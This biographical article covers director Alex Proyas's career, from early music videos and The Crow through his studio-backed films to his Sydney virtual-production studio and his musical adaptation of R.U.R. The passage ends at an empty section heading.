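# Alex Proyas's career, from music videos and The Crow to AI-assisted films

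## From film school and music videos to The Crow

Alex Proyas is an Australian film director, born in 1963 in Alexandria, Egypt, and raised in Sydney. His best-known films are *The Crow* (1994), *Dark City* (1998), *I, Robot* (2004), *Knowing* (2009) and *Gods of Egypt* (2016). He started with music videos and commercials in the 1980s and made his first feature, *Spirits of the Air, Gremlins of the Clouds*, in Australia on a very small budget. He also directed *Garage Days* (2002), a Sydney rock comedy. He has made no large Hollywood production since *Gods of Egypt*. In 2019 he founded a small Sydney studio, the Heretic Foundation, and in 2024 he began filming *R.U.R.*, a musical version of Karel Čapek's play about robots. He now makes features with generative AI, software trained on large collections of existing works to produce new images, video, sound or text on request.

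Much of Proyas's career has been shaped by who pays for a film and who decides which version audiences see. A Hollywood studio normally finances and distributes a film itself and keeps final cut, the contractual right to decide which version reaches cinemas. An independent producer combines money from private investors, government subsidies, bank loans and pre-sales of distribution rights in individual territories before the film is made. Those backers can also negotiate a say in the edit, so working outside the studios does not by itself give a director final cut. Directors tend to get it after a hit or by paying for the work themselves. Proyas told Gray, in *The Crow director Alex Proyas on navigating studio systems*, that he did not have final cut on *I, Robot*, and that he paid for his recent short films himself, with nobody telling him what to change.

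### Film school, videos and commercials

Proyas's family moved to Sydney when he was three, and he grew up on a housing estate in the suburb of Waterloo. In *Writing & Directing Legendary Science Fiction Films with Alex Proyas*, he told the podcast host Ferrari that his father took him to *2001: A Space Odyssey* when he was about six, and that he was making films on a Super 8 camera by age ten. He left high school early, worked in an animation studio, and at 17 entered the Australian Film, Television and Radio School (AFTRS), the national film school.

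The University of Pittsburgh's *Director Filmographies* dates his shorts *Neon* and *Groping* to 1980 and *Strange Residues* to 1981. He co-directed the first two with Salik Silverstein, shot *Groping* and edited *Strange Residues*. His memories of the school are mixed. He told Ferrari that most of the lecturers had stopped working in the industry, and that they taught students how to fit into it, which in Australia often meant shooting television news. He decided instead that a director should make the film without waiting for anyone to approve the story or the budget.

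Proyas and some fellow graduates then rented an office and made videos for friends' bands for little more than the price of the film stock, until record companies noticed and began to pay. Two videos from 1986 made his name in Australia. In "Don't Dream It's Over", for Crowded House, the singer Neil Finn walks with his guitar through the rooms of a dreamlike house. For "Kiss the Dirt", Proyas took the rock band INXS into the South Australian desert, and he used a similar landscape in his first feature. The two videos competed at the 1987 ARIA Awards, the Australian recording industry's prizes, where "Don't Dream It's Over" won best video. Foreign acts soon hired him too, among them Yes, Mike Oldfield and the German band Alphaville, whose 1989 video collection *Songlines* includes his "Mysteries of Love".

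In Los Angeles he joined Propaganda Films, a production company whose directors included David Fincher, Michael Bay and Spike Jonze. They valued videos and commercials, he told Terblanche in *Alex Proyas on Directing on the Set of the Future*, because they could try an idea immediately and use it in later projects. He called the work "a great proving ground for new techniques". A commercial needs one image and one narrative statement, he said, whereas on a feature the director is "at the mercy of the story, and the studio, and the finances". Proyas was returning to commercials at the time and promoting his own studio's methods, which may explain some of his enthusiasm. Perhaps more importantly, clients and record companies had left him alone in those early years, he told Ferrari, and he assumed that all directors worked that way.

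### Spirits of the Air, Gremlins of the Clouds

Proyas wrote, directed and co-produced his first feature for A$500,000. He shot it on 16mm film near Broken Hill, a mining town in the far west of New South Wales, and in a Sydney studio. In the film, a brother and sister live alone on a treeless plain in a ruined future, and a fugitive named Smith arrives with three pursuers behind him. The brother, who uses a wheelchair, persuades Smith that the only way past the cliffs to the north is to build a flying machine, while the sister decides that Smith is a demon.

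Reference works date the film to 1987, 1988 or 1989. It opened on 29 June 1989, but the Australian Film Institute (AFI) had already nominated it in its 1988 awards, so Proyas had finished it by then. The 1987 date can only refer to the production or to an early completion.

The film's two AFI nominations were for production design and costume design. The Australian critic David Stratton also admired its design and "special vision", but complained of "lethargy and stiltedness". It won a special prize at the Yubari fantastic film festival in Japan in 1990. No box-office figure survives, so commercially the film shows little beyond how cheaply Proyas could build a world. He told Ferrari that his backers left him alone creatively on four features he made before *I, Robot*. Counting back, these are this film, *The Crow*, *Dark City* and *Garage Days*.

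### Making The Crow

*The Crow* was Proyas's first American feature, though it is often mistakenly called his first feature overall. It is based on a comic by James O'Barr, who began drawing it in 1981 after a drunk driver killed his fiancée. In the film, a rock musician named Eric Draven returns from the dead a year after a gang murdered him and his fiancée, and hunts down the killers one by one.

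At the suggestion of his co-producer Jeff Most, the producer Edward R. Pressman was looking mainly at directors of videos and commercials. Proyas had spent a month meeting Hollywood producers who asked what sort of films he wanted to make. His offers included a *Nightmare on Elm Street* sequel, but he did not want to work in a world that someone else had built. Pressman struck him as eccentric and different from the rest. Proyas told Ferrari that he did not care much for the script Pressman handed him, but the comic intrigued him.

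Proyas wanted to make a kind of anti-Batman. Tim Burton's Batman films had a Gothic city and a tongue-in-cheek tone, while Proyas wanted a broken-down city on fire, with drugs and real danger in it. He wanted the hero's clothes to move like a cape in the action scenes without including an actual cape, so he and his star, Brandon Lee, chose a long black leather coat. Proyas traces the coat to *Carlito's Way*, which cannot be quite right, since that film opened in November 1993, after he had shot most of his own. The cinematographer, Dariusz Wolski, recalls a "shoestring" budget in the American Society of Cinematographers' *The Crow (1994) / Dariusz Wolski, ASC*. Wolski drained the colour from most of the film and saved bold colour for the flashbacks. According to Mental Floss' *18 Fascinating Facts About The Crow*, Eric's white face and black lines took between 35 minutes and an hour to apply,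 and a slitted rubber mask kept the pattern the same each day. Proyas and Lee both disliked the make-up at first.

Filming began in Wilmington, North Carolina, on 1 February 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Miramax’s ‘Crow’ Quietly Takes Flight* (1994) reports that live power lines severely burned a carpenter, a stuntman broke ribs after nine hours' work, and a storm wrecked some of the sets. Some people blamed the accidents on overworked non-union crews and penny-pinching producers.

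On 31 March Lee, who was 28, was filming the scene in which the gang shoots Eric. Weeks earlier the prop crew, short of time and money, had made dummy cartridges for a close-up of the revolver by emptying the powder from live rounds. They left the primers in. When someone pulled the trigger, a primer had just enough force to push a bullet into the barrel, where it stuck. For Lee's scene the crew loaded blanks, which have powder but no bullet. The firearms specialist had gone home early and nobody checked the barrel, so the blank fired the stuck bullet with almost the force of a live round. It hit Lee in the abdomen, and he died in hospital. The district attorney found no "willful and wanton" negligence. The state's workplace safety agency fined the production company $77,000 for three violations, and Lee's mother sued and settled out of court.

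### Finishing the film without Lee

Eight days of filming remained, three of which were to have involved Lee, according to Den of Geek's *The Superhero Movie Legacy of The Crow*. Proyas nearly gave up, and Pressman told the Los Angeles Times that the director "felt like he couldn't go on". Lee's fiancée, Eliza Hutton, said publicly that Lee had considered this his best performance and would have wanted them to finish the film. Pressman and the eventual distributor, Miramax, said they would not have gone ahead without the blessing of Hutton and Lee's family. Hutton and Lee's mother were unavailable when the paper sought their comment in April 1994, so readers had to rely mainly on Pressman and Miramax, who were selling the film, for an account of the family's part in the decision. Filming resumed on 26 May 1993, eight weeks after Lee's death.

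Lee had not shot all of the flashbacks, so new writers first added narration and scenes that could work without him. The film-makers also dropped the Skull Cowboy, a spirit guide who explained the rules of Eric's return. Den of Geek attributes the cut to the dialogue the Cowboy shared with Eric. Proyas gave Ferrari another reason, which was that the Cowboy seemed to belong to another film whenever he appeared in the edit. One of the Cowboy's speeches warned Eric that he would become vulnerable if he helped the living. In the finished film, Eric loses his powers when a villain wounds the crow, which the audience understands without a speech.

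Lee's stunt double Chad Stahelski, who later directed the *John Wick* films, stood in for him in new shots that needed Eric's body. Winnert, in *The Crow*, counts a couple of sequences with doubles seen from a distance. Distance, shadow and rain can help hide a double, but some shots still needed Lee himself.

Those went to the effects company Dream Quest Images. Its artists searched the existing takes for usable footage of Lee and put him into scenes he had never filmed, as the supervisor Tim Landry discusses in befores & afters' *Tim Landry reflects on his time at Dream Quest* (2024). They mainly used rotoscoping, in which an artist traces the actor's outline frame by frame and places him over a different background. For example, Looper's *Here's How They Finished The Crow After Brandon Lee Died During Filming* explains that for Eric's return to his old apartment, the artists combined unused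 footage of Lee with a separate shot of the apartment set. Den of Geek reports that they placed Lee's face on Stahelski's body for other shots.

Proyas plays the technology down. He told Ferrari that cutting Lee out of one scene and putting him in another was really the extent of it. Even allowing for the face replacement, the artists were rearranging a performance Lee had already given, and they had to cover only about three days' worth of it. Because the method relied on existing footage, it would not have worked if Lee had died in the first week of shooting.

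The Los Angeles Times put the cost of The Crow at $14 million. Den of Geek puts the original budget at $15 million, to which Miramax added $8 million to complete the film, giving the usually cited total of about $23 million. Paramount was the first distributor. The Los Angeles Times reported at the time that Paramount decided to drop out in September 1993 because it found the film too disturbing after Lee's death, while Den of Geek says Paramount left before filming resumed.

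*The Crow* opened in the United States on 13 May 1994 and earned $11.8 million in its first weekend and about $94 million worldwide. Reviews were mostly good and focused on Lee. The Seattle Times' *Irony Surrounds Lee's Eerie Performance In `The Crow'* (1994) collected praise from three national critics, one of whom called him "the best thing about the movie". Ebert, in *The Crow*, was glad that nobody had shelved the film. Few reviewers could separate Lee's performance from his death, and James Berardinelli, in ReelViews' *Crow, The (United States, 1994)*, called the film "a fitting epitaph".

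The success brought Proyas opportunities that he was slow to take. He withdrew from his next job, the children's film *Casper*, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Proyas, Alex*. Instead, he made short films about dreams, and he told Ferrari that he did so partly to recover his love of being on a set after seeing a friend die. One of them, a ten-minute black-and-white science fiction film, cost him $300,000 of his own money, after which he concluded that other people should fund his films.

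### The dispute over the 2024 remake

Proyas took no part in the sequels, which follow other characters. He objected specifically to a new film about Eric Draven. In remarks reported by Collinson (2016), he said he had completed the original solely to honour Lee and wanted Hollywood to leave it as Lee's legacy. He argued against a reboot again in a long Facebook post, covered in The Playlist's *‘The Crow’ Director Alex Proyas Speaks Out Against Reboot* (2017).

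The remake went ahead with Rupert Sanders directing and Bill Skarsgård as Eric. When fans attacked the trailer in March 2024, Proyas wrote that he took no joy in negativity about other film-makers' work, but that the response "speaks volumes". The A.V. Club's *Original The Crow director Alex Proyas is still very mad* agreed that he had a solid case, but pointed out that a late-1990s television series had already retold Eric's story with another actor.

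Sanders addressed the concern about Lee but stood by the remake. TheWrap's *Original ‘The Crow’ Director Says Fan Backlash to Remake ‘Speaks Volumes’* quotes an interview in which he said that the tragedy had been on the crew's minds throughout and that he hoped Lee would be proud. Cain (2024) reported that he had also banned all firing weapons from his set because of Lee's death. The producer Molly Hassell was less conciliatory. In comments carried by JoBlo's *The Crow reboot producer is surprised the original filmmakers aren’t more accepting*, she said she was surprised that the new film had not made the original film-makers prouder, and called it "a necessary step" in dealing with old themes of love and loss. The original film-makers did not all oppose the remake, as UCSF's *The Crow*, an entry in a database of smoking in films, lists Pressman among its producers.

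The same entry lists the remake's budget as $50 million and its box office as $9.3 million. This heavy loss doesn't prove that audiences stayed away out of loyalty to Lee. The British Film Institute's review, *The Crow*, describes a lifeless film with no passion between its leads. Proyas enjoyed the remake's poor box office. After its $4.6 million opening weekend, he wrote that he had thought it "a cynical cash-grab" and that there was apparently not much cash to grab, in posts quoted in Wilding's *1994's THE CROW Director Alex Proyas Takes Delight* (2024). Four months earlier, he had told Gray that he tried never to say anything bad about anyone else's film.

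## Studio films from Dark City to Gods of Egypt, and the disputes over them

Between 1998 and 2016, Proyas made four large films with American studio money. He fell out with the studios over *Dark City* and *I, Robot*, praised the company behind *Knowing*, and blamed critics for the reception of *Gods of Egypt*.

| Film | Studio | Budget | Worldwide gross | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
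| *Dark City* (1998) | New Line Cinema | $27 million | $27.2 million | 78% |
| *I, Robot* (2004) | 20th Century Fox | $105–120 million | $353.1 million | 57% |
| *Knowing* (2009) | Summit Entertainment | $50 million | $186.5 million | 35% |
| *Gods of Egypt* (2016) | Summit and its owner, Lionsgate | $140 million | $150.7 million | 15% |

The review scores come from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects reviews. Cinemas keep roughly half of ticket sales, and these budgets leave out marketing, so a film whose ticket sales only match its budget loses money in cinemas.

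### Dark City

In *Dark City*, John Murdoch (Rufus Sewell) wakes in a hotel with no memory and finds a murdered woman in the room. He discovers that aliens called the Strangers put the city to sleep at midnight, rearrange its buildings and give people new memories. They are trying to learn what makes humans individuals.

The story was Proyas's own. He first imagined a 1940s detective who slowly goes insane because the facts of a case don't add up, then shifted the focus to the man the detective is chasing. The project passed through three studios. The first wanted a co-writer to make the script more commercial, he told Simpson in the interview *Dark City*, so he suggested the British television dramatist Dennis Potter, knowing Potter wouldn't do that. Potter wrote back and told him to leave the script alone. Proyas places this after *The Crow* did well, but Potter died less than four weeks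 after that film opened, so the discussions probably began earlier. Proyas eventually finished the script with Lem Dobbs and David S. Goyer, and he credits them with giving it a more audience-friendly voice.

New Line let Proyas shoot *Dark City* in Sydney largely as he liked. The crew built the city as a set and saved money by stretching canvas over metal frames. For the Strangers' underground railway, they made one car and one stretch of corridor, and drove the car through it repeatedly. The trouble started when New Line showed the edited film to a test audience. JoBlo's *Dark City (1998) Alex Proyas* says the screening wasn't a disaster and nobody walked out, but Proyas remembers the film testing very poorly.

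New Line feared the film would confuse viewers and pressed for an opening narration. In it, a doctor who works for the Strangers explains who they are, which Murdoch spends much of the film finding out. Proyas wrote the narration himself and told Simpson it was "the quickest way to kill my child and leave much of it intact", because it headed off more destructive ideas. He had in mind Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner*, which also came out with a narration that Scott later removed.

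Proyas has blamed the studio more over the years. In ScreenAnarchy's *Alex Proyas Interview* (2008), he said that his instinct at the time was to speed a film up when something wasn't working. In Time Techland's *Underrated Alex Proyas Talks Dark City, Dracula Year Zero* (2010), he said he had agreed reluctantly, but had also thought that simplifying the film might help it. By 2025 he was telling Simpson that the studio had forced the compromise on him and that its suggestions had little merit. The earlier versions are less flattering to him and probably nearer the truth. He also told Ferrari that backers left him alone on the four features before *I, Robot*, which is a fair description of the shooting of *Dark City* but not of the edit.

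*Dark City* opened in fourth place in February 1998, while *Titanic* was still first after ten weeks. Proyas complained to Time Techland that New Line had marketed it as a horror film and dumped it into cinemas, although he had wanted an element of horror in it. Roger Ebert named it the best film of the year. Todd McCarthy, in *Variety*, saw a few second-hand ideas that weren't much fun. Its reputation grew on DVD, and The Quietus' *Further Down the Spiral* later called it his "least tainted major studio film to date".

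That following persuaded New Line to pay for a director's cut, released in 2008. Proyas worked on the cut over 18 months on a small budget, while other studios were paying for his trips to Los Angeles. He removed the narration and restored the slower pace. Shortly before the release he put the added material at 15 or 16 minutes, but JoBlo's *What Happened to Dark City (1998)?* gives 11. Much of it is extra lines and slightly longer scenes. In this version, Jennifer Connelly, who plays Murdoch's wife, sings in her own voice, the murder victims are more developed as characters, and Murdoch notices that his fingerprints are spirals. Paste's *The Battle of the Cuts* also found small changes to the colour and effects that most viewers would miss.

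In his post *Revisiting Dark City*, Proyas called this the "CORRECT version" and urged newcomers to watch it first. He was more modest with Simpson, describing it as the best version he could salvage. The editors had trimmed frames from every shot in 1998, and he did not have the resources to restore them all.

### I, Robot

Proyas followed *Dark City* with *Garage Days* (2002), a small Australian comedy that "disappeared rather rapidly", according to Dark Horizons' *Alex Proyas for “I, Robot”*. *I, Robot* was a far bigger film. Will Smith plays a detective in Chicago in 2035 who distrusts robots and suspects one called Sonny of murdering a scientist. His investigation leads to VIKI, the central computer of the company that makes the robots.

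*I, Robot* takes its title from a 1950 story collection by Isaac Asimov, but its script originally had no connection to him. Jeff Vintar wrote it as *Hardwired*, a murder mystery set on one floor of a high-tech building, where the detective is the only human and the suspects are machines. In Screenwriter's Utopia's *Jeff Vintar was Hardwired for I,ROBOT* (2004), he recalled selling it to Disney in 1995. Disney moved the story to a space station, and a later draft replaced the detective with marines hunting a monster. Fox then took over the project. Vintar went to Australia for a month, and in the spring of 2000 he and Proyas expanded his original mystery to cover a whole city.

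Fox then acquired the rights to Asimov's book and asked whether *Hardwired* could become the first of a series. Vintar says this took few changes. His heroine, a security officer named Flynn, became Susan Calvin, Asimov's robot psychologist. The company became U.S. Robotics, and Vintar added Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. He also took a scene from "Little Lost Robot", in which a robot hides among identical ones. Vintar thought his script fitted well with Asimov's stories because they are also puzzles about how a robot could have broken its rules. Smith's casting then justified a larger budget. Akiva Goldsman rewrote the script for him, and the number of robots in the hiding scene rose from about 50 to 1,000.

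Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires robots to obey people unless an order conflicts with the First. The Third requires them to protect themselves unless that conflicts with either of the first two.

VIKI justifies ruling people by the First Law's ban on letting humans come to harm through inaction. Humans fight wars and damage their planet, and VIKI calculates that they will eventually wipe themselves out if left alone. VIKI also applies the law to humanity as a whole, so harming some people becomes acceptable if it saves the rest. It can ignore orders to stop because the Second Law, which requires obedience, gives way to the First. VIKI therefore uses the robots to impose a curfew and attack anyone who resists. Sonny can help the detective because the murdered scientist gave this one robot the ability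 to disobey the laws.

Asimov had used a similar idea in "The Evitable Conflict", where computers that manage the world economy put humanity's interests above those of individuals. But his machines steer people quietly, and he disliked stories about robots turning on their makers, a tradition that goes back to *R.U.R.*, the play Proyas later began to film.

Proyas and Smith wanted a serious film, while Fox kept asking for more jokes. Proyas told Gray that they agreed to shoot a serious take, then a take with a one-liner. In a test screening of the version with jokes, 96% of the audience chose one of the top two ratings, which he says was Fox's best result ever. Fox would not let him test his own version, and he had no time to finish it because the release date was already set. This fits the account of Vintar, who had seen some of the raw footage but not the finished film, and who described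 Smith's performance as intense and dark.

In 2009, Proyas told the film site CHUD that Fox's head, Tom Rothman, had sent "evil minions" with his instructions, and that he would never work for the studio again. He was angrier about Fox in GamesRadar+'s *INTERVIEW Knowing director Alex Proyas*, but said he was not dissatisfied with *I, Robot* and had kept quiet on its release so that people would not think he was. He said the fights over the film had damaged his state of mind and even his health. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction quotes his conclusion that "the bigger the budget, the smaller the ideas."

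In its review of *I, Robot*, Deep Focus Review also blames Fox's control, and criticizes the product placement and excessive comic relief. Kim Newman, in *Empire*, thought the film had brains as well as muscles. Opening-weekend audiences gave it an average grade of A−, so Fox's commercial judgement looks sound, although nobody can say how the serious version would have done. The remark about small ideas is a little unfair. Even with the jokes, the film keeps VIKI's case for taking away people's freedom to keep them safe, which is a fairly large idea for a $100 million summer film.

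### Knowing

*Knowing* follows an astrophysicist (Nicolas Cage) whose son brings home a page of numbers from a 50-year-old time capsule. The numbers are the dates, places and death tolls of major disasters, the last of which is a solar flare that will destroy life on Earth.

The script for *Knowing* had stalled at Columbia Pictures before the production company Escape Artists picked it up. Proyas joined in 2005 and rewrote it many times, alone and with others. Summit financed the whole film, and Proyas shot it mainly in Melbourne. He said in Den of Geek's *Alex Proyas* that Summit had "let me do everything I wanted to do", and in Dark Horizons' *Alex Proyas for "Knowing"* that he had the correct budget. His praise deserves some caution because he was promoting the film, and he had hidden his unhappiness while promoting *I, Robot*.

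Proyas wanted the disasters to look brutally real. In the best-known scene, Cage watches a plane crash beside a road and tries to rescue passengers from the burning wreck, in what looks like one continuous two-minute shot. The crew spent two days setting it up and two days filming it on an unfinished freeway, using both real and computer-generated pieces of aircraft. Proyas avoided cuts because he thought that cuts and visible effects would get in the way of the emotion.

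The film opened at number one at the American box office and grossed 3.7 times its budget, a better ratio than that of *I, Robot*. Critics were much less impressed. A. O. Scott wrote in *The New York Times* that its two hours would make viewers long for the end of the world. But Ebert gave it four stars out of four and called it "among the best science-fiction films I've seen". Much of the disagreement was about the ending, in which mysterious beings carry a few children to another planet and everyone else dies. Peter Bradshaw of *The Guardian* admired the film for going through with it.

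### Paradise Lost and Gods of Egypt

Proyas then tried to return to larger films. He spent several years on *Dracula Year Zero*, a medieval epic for Universal, but never got to make it. He came closer with *Paradise Lost*, an action film based on John Milton's poem about Satan's revolt against God, with Bradley Cooper as Lucifer. Legendary Pictures planned to shoot it in Sydney, but cancelled it in February 2012 over the cost of the visual effects.

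Three months later he was working on *Gods of Egypt* for Summit with Matt Sazama and Burk Sharpless, who wrote the Dracula script. In the film, the god Set murders the king of Egypt and tears out the eyes of the heir, Horus. Horus joins forces with a human thief who wants to bring his girlfriend back from the dead.

Proyas also produced Gods of Egypt, and he wanted to make an expensive film outside any existing franchise. Lionsgate hoped it would start a new one. An Australian tax credit covered 46% of the budget, about $64 million, and pre-sales to foreign distributors covered most of the rest. The gods are nine feet tall, so the crew placed actors at different distances from the camera to exaggerate the difference in size. They also filmed some actors separately with a computer-controlled camera that could repeat its movements exactly. Chadwick Boseman, who plays the god Thoth, spent three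 days performing one scene with many copies of himself.

Most of the main actors were white. The Australian writer Ruby Hamad objected when filming began in March 2014, but the wider protest came in November 2015, when Lionsgate released posters of the characters. Lionsgate and Proyas apologised that month for not casting more diversely. The director Ava DuVernay said such apologies never happened and this one was worth noting. Todd Boyd, a professor who studies race and popular culture, said the company was trying to "have it both ways" by keeping its cast while asking people not to object to it. Boseman, one of the few black actors in a major role, agreed with the critics and said he had taken the part so that audiences would see someone of African descent as Thoth.

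Proyas defended himself at greater length shortly before the release. He said the film was a fantasy and that he had made the cast as diverse as he was allowed to. He cited a shortage of English-speaking Egyptian actors, Australian limits on imported actors, and the studio's demand for names that would sell tickets. The last explanation is the weakest. Scott Mendelson pointed out in *Forbes* that hardly anyone in the cast, except perhaps Gerard Butler, who plays Set, could be expected to draw an audience.

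*The Hollywood Reporter* estimated that Lionsgate lost up to $90 million, which is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that it had risked less than $10 million on the production. Lionsgate also spent an estimated $30 million on marketing, and its share of the $31 million in North American ticket sales would have been around $15 million. Those figures imply a loss of about $25 million before home video. The higher estimate may include costs that taxpayers and foreign distributors had covered. Lionsgate never made a sequel.

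When the reviews appeared, Proyas called the critics "diseased vultures" on Facebook. He accused them of copying one another's opinions and of shouting "white-wash" to look politically correct. He had made the first complaint before, telling Time Techland in 2010 that Ebert was the last critic with original thoughts. He also claimed that critics had savaged his earlier films on release, which is wrong about *The Crow* and *Dark City*. Critics did not all agree about *Gods of Egypt*. Jordan Hoffman of *The Guardian* called it ridiculous and offensive, but also "a tremendous amount of fun". Ignatiy Vishnevetsky of The A.V. Club found it repetitive but clearly better than *Wrath of the Titans*, a similar film about Greek gods.

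*Gods of Egypt* earned Proyas a nomination for the Golden Raspberry, or Razzie, for worst director. The award went to Dinesh D'Souza and Bruce Schooley for *Hillary's America*, though some accounts wrongly say Proyas won. He has not disowned *Gods of Egypt*. In 2024 he told Gray that he had made it for the 12-year-old *Star Wars* fan he once was.

### Testing his complaint about studios

Proyas's case is strongest for *Dark City*. The narration gave away the mystery and the film still failed in cinemas, so his compromise gained him nothing. But New Line had put $27 million into a strange original story by a director with one hit, and it later paid for him to repair the film. He is convincing about how much Fox interfered with *I, Robot*, but less convincing about whether this hurt the film commercially. *Knowing* made money, and its studio left him alone. He admitted to Den of Geek that he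 objected to the people then running Fox, not to the studio itself, and he had enjoyed making *Garage Days* with another Fox executive, Peter Rice.

Studio interference can't fully explain the reviews of Proyas's films either. They got worse with every film, and the drop from *I, Robot* to *Knowing* came just when he gained more freedom.

He also needed studio money. He told Den of Geek that he was not satisfied with people talking in a room, and that the images he wanted were unfortunately expensive. Without a studio he could hardly have paid for a city built indoors or a thousand robots. Studio money also brought public support. He told Gray that he gets enormous help in Australia when he brings in US$80 million, and much less when he doesn't. In return, Fox could insist on jokes and Legendary could cancel *Paradise Lost*. Proyas accepts part of this arrangement, and told CHUD that directors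 who don't earn back their investors' money won't get to make another film.

Proyas had long hoped that technology would make films cheaper to produce. In 2008 he told ScreenAnarchy that a $50 million film could by then look as good as a $100 million one. *Knowing* cost $50 million, but *Gods of Egypt* cost nearly three times as much. He now makes a similar argument for AI, telling Gray that it could let independent directors make films they otherwise couldn't.

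## The Heretic Foundation studio in Sydney and R.U.R.

After *Gods of Egypt*, Proyas built his own studio, the Heretic Foundation, in Alexandria, an inner suburb of Sydney that shares its name with his birthplace in Egypt. Some accounts date the studio to 2019 and others to 2020. Either date is reasonable, because the Australian trade magazine IF reported on the construction in late 2019 and, early the next year, reported the name and an official launch planned for March.

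Proyas wanted a place where a few people could make a whole film cheaply. He said he would "smash the mold" for independent Australian film-makers, and planned to run workshops and mentor younger directors. In Kadner's *Podcast: Alex Proyas*, recorded about 2022, he said that cheaper tools would free film-makers from "the tyranny of studio investments". He thought, for example, that he could now make the cancelled *Paradise Lost* for perhaps a quarter of its old budget.

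The first version of the studio was small, with a green screen measuring 5 by 10 metres and 5.5 metres high, remote-controlled lights, a digital camera kit, and rooms for editing, effects and sound. Proyas enjoys shooting, editing and mixing sound himself, and he could do all three in the same building. He later negotiated with investors over a much larger complex, but in 2023 he was still planning to film *R.U.R.* in Alexandria.

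Heretic supplies the stage, visual effects and editing facilities. Proyas's other company, Mystery Clock Cinema, develops and produces the films, and his YouTube channel is named after it. Advanced Television's *108 Media launches worldwide sales and packaging on Sister Darkness* lists him as Heretic's chief executive and creative director. He can therefore produce a film through one company and make it at the other without going through a studio executive. His position also means that most claims about Heretic's savings come from someone with an interest in promoting the studio.

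### How virtual production works

Heretic specialises in virtual production, filming real actors while a computer places them in a digital set in real time. Artists first build the set as a three-dimensional model and load it into a game engine, software written for video games that can redraw a scene many times a second. A tracking system follows the physical camera's position and angle, and the engine moves a virtual camera through the digital set to match. If the operator crouches or steps sideways, the background shifts as a real one would.

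The crew can then combine the actors with the set in two ways. On an LED stage, the engine displays the set on a wall of bright video panels behind the actors, and the camera films both together. On a green-screen stage, the computer replaces the green in the camera's picture with the digital set, a process called keying. The director sees the combined shot on a monitor and can edit with it, but artists usually refine it afterwards.

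Proyas used an early form of this on *I, Robot*. While Will Smith ran around a green stage, a system called Encodacam showed a model of the thousand robots on a monitor. Proyas told Terblanche that it looked like *Pong*, the 1970s video game, but it let him see, for example, whether lowering the camera would hide Smith behind the robots. He estimates that 85 to 90% of *Gods of Egypt* takes place in entirely digital surroundings. Its crew still had to move from stage to stage, whereas a crew can now stay in one place and change the surroundings.

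Virtual production saves money mainly on travel and large sets. Beck (2025), in *Workstations for Virtual Production*, adds that crews don't have to wait for the weather and can reuse a digital set for extra shots or a sequel. Beck manages products for Dell, which sells the necessary computers, so he has a commercial reason to emphasize the savings. Another Dell publication, *LEDs, camera, action*, is more informative about the risks. It describes a company called Orbital Studios and puts the cost of a stoppage during filming at up to $6,000 a minute. Artists also have to finish an LED background before the shoot, because the camera records it along with the actors. Proyas told Kadner that Heretic struggled to find people in Australia who knew the new software.

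Proyas likes LED walls for closer shots, in which the audience can't see the actors' feet touch the ground, and generally prefers green screen for wide shots or for actors moving through a landscape. Hard sunlight is difficult to recreate in any studio because a strong lamp covers only a small area, so he puts a running actor on a treadmill under the lamp. He thinks this difficulty is why LED productions such as the *Star Wars* series *The Mandalorian* so often take place at dusk or under cloud. Heretic offers both LED panels and live-keyed green screen, as IF reported in early 2023, and has used each on different films.

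### The studio's first projects

Proyas planned to open the studio with a short film, *Mask of the Evil Apparition*. Bonnie Ferguson plays Olivia, a young woman lost in a dreamlike city at night and hunted by a cult called the Mysterious Ones. Dean Kyrwood plays psychic twin brothers who try to help her home. The story resembles *Dark City*, in which the Strangers pursue Murdoch through a city of permanent night. Proyas finished the film and intended to release it free on YouTube, so it was unlikely to earn back its cost.

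*Mercy Road* (2023), a thriller directed by John Curran with Proyas as one of its producers, was a more serious test. Luke Bracey's character spends most of the film driving. According to IF, Bracey sat in a car in Heretic's studio while LED screens showed the passing surroundings. The magazine believed it was Australia's first fully virtual feature shoot. Proyas told Kadner that he had just finished an entirely virtual independent film for $6 million or $7 million. He didn't name it, but *Mercy Road* fits the description. The film suited the method unusually well, since a man in a car doesn't have to walk across a landscape and the windows limit what the audience can see outside. It showed that Heretic could deliver a feature, but left open whether the studio could create an entire fictional world on the same budget.

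*Sister Darkness* would have been a harder job. Proyas wrote this horror film about Alice, an unhappy newlywed in 1930s Britain who meets her double, Isla. In Rue Morgue's *“THE CROW’s” Alex Proyas is prepping a new horror movie*, he promised that it would be "a milestone in the use of virtual production at this scale". The sales company 108 Media joined as a partner. ATV Today reported an estimated budget of US$35 million and a shoot planned from late 2022 into 2023, but the shoot never happened.

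Heretic did film a related short, *Dark Sister*, entirely on green screen. Its heroines have the same names, but it takes place in the 1900s. Proyas's companies had put as much as A$250,000 into it before they asked the public to help fund post-production. The campaign page, Heretic Foundation's *DARK SISTER*, records US$3,919 from 19 backers, or 12% of the goal. About four-fifths of that came from two backers who bought associate producer credits. Proyas's old films have a large following, but few of those fans were willing to pay for a new short.

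Backers of *Dark Sister* could also receive subscriptions to VidiVerse, a streaming service that Proyas had announced in 2021 as an alternative to YouTube for independent film-makers. Asia TV Forum said the launch was planned for early 2022, and a later speaker biography from Eventive described the service as running and aimed at makers of short films. VidiVerse was meant to give directors a way to sell their cheaply made films, which Heretic could not do. There is little sign that it found a large audience, and Proyas went back to ordinary distributors for his features.

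### The story of R.U.R.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, introduced the word "robot", which comes from a Czech word for forced labour. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that manufactures artificial workers on an island and sells them around the world. The robots, made of living matter rather than metal, replace human labour, then revolt and kill everyone except one engineer.

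Proyas had known the story since childhood. He decided in late 2022 that it would work as a virtual production and rewrote it substantially to deal with AI. In his version, a young woman named Helena visits the factory to free the robots from exploitation. She plots to give them souls, with disastrous results. The film is a musical comedy set in an imaginary, futuristic 1920s.

In a statement quoted in Film Stories' *R.U.R*, Proyas said the play was about "man abusing technology". A year later he told Anderson, in *Alex Proyas • DARK CITY*, that it was a satire on capitalism with a Marxist view of the world. The two readings are compatible, since the factory's owners invent the robots to get workers they needn't pay. But calling the play Marxist goes too far, as Čapek published an essay in 1924 explaining why he was not a communist.

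Proyas's model for the tone is *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy about nuclear war. He told Anderson that Kubrick could respond to the threat of his time only by making a farce of it, and that he wanted to do the same with AI. Satirizing AI is slightly awkward for a production that advertises how much time it saves by using AI.

### Paying for R.U.R. and filming it

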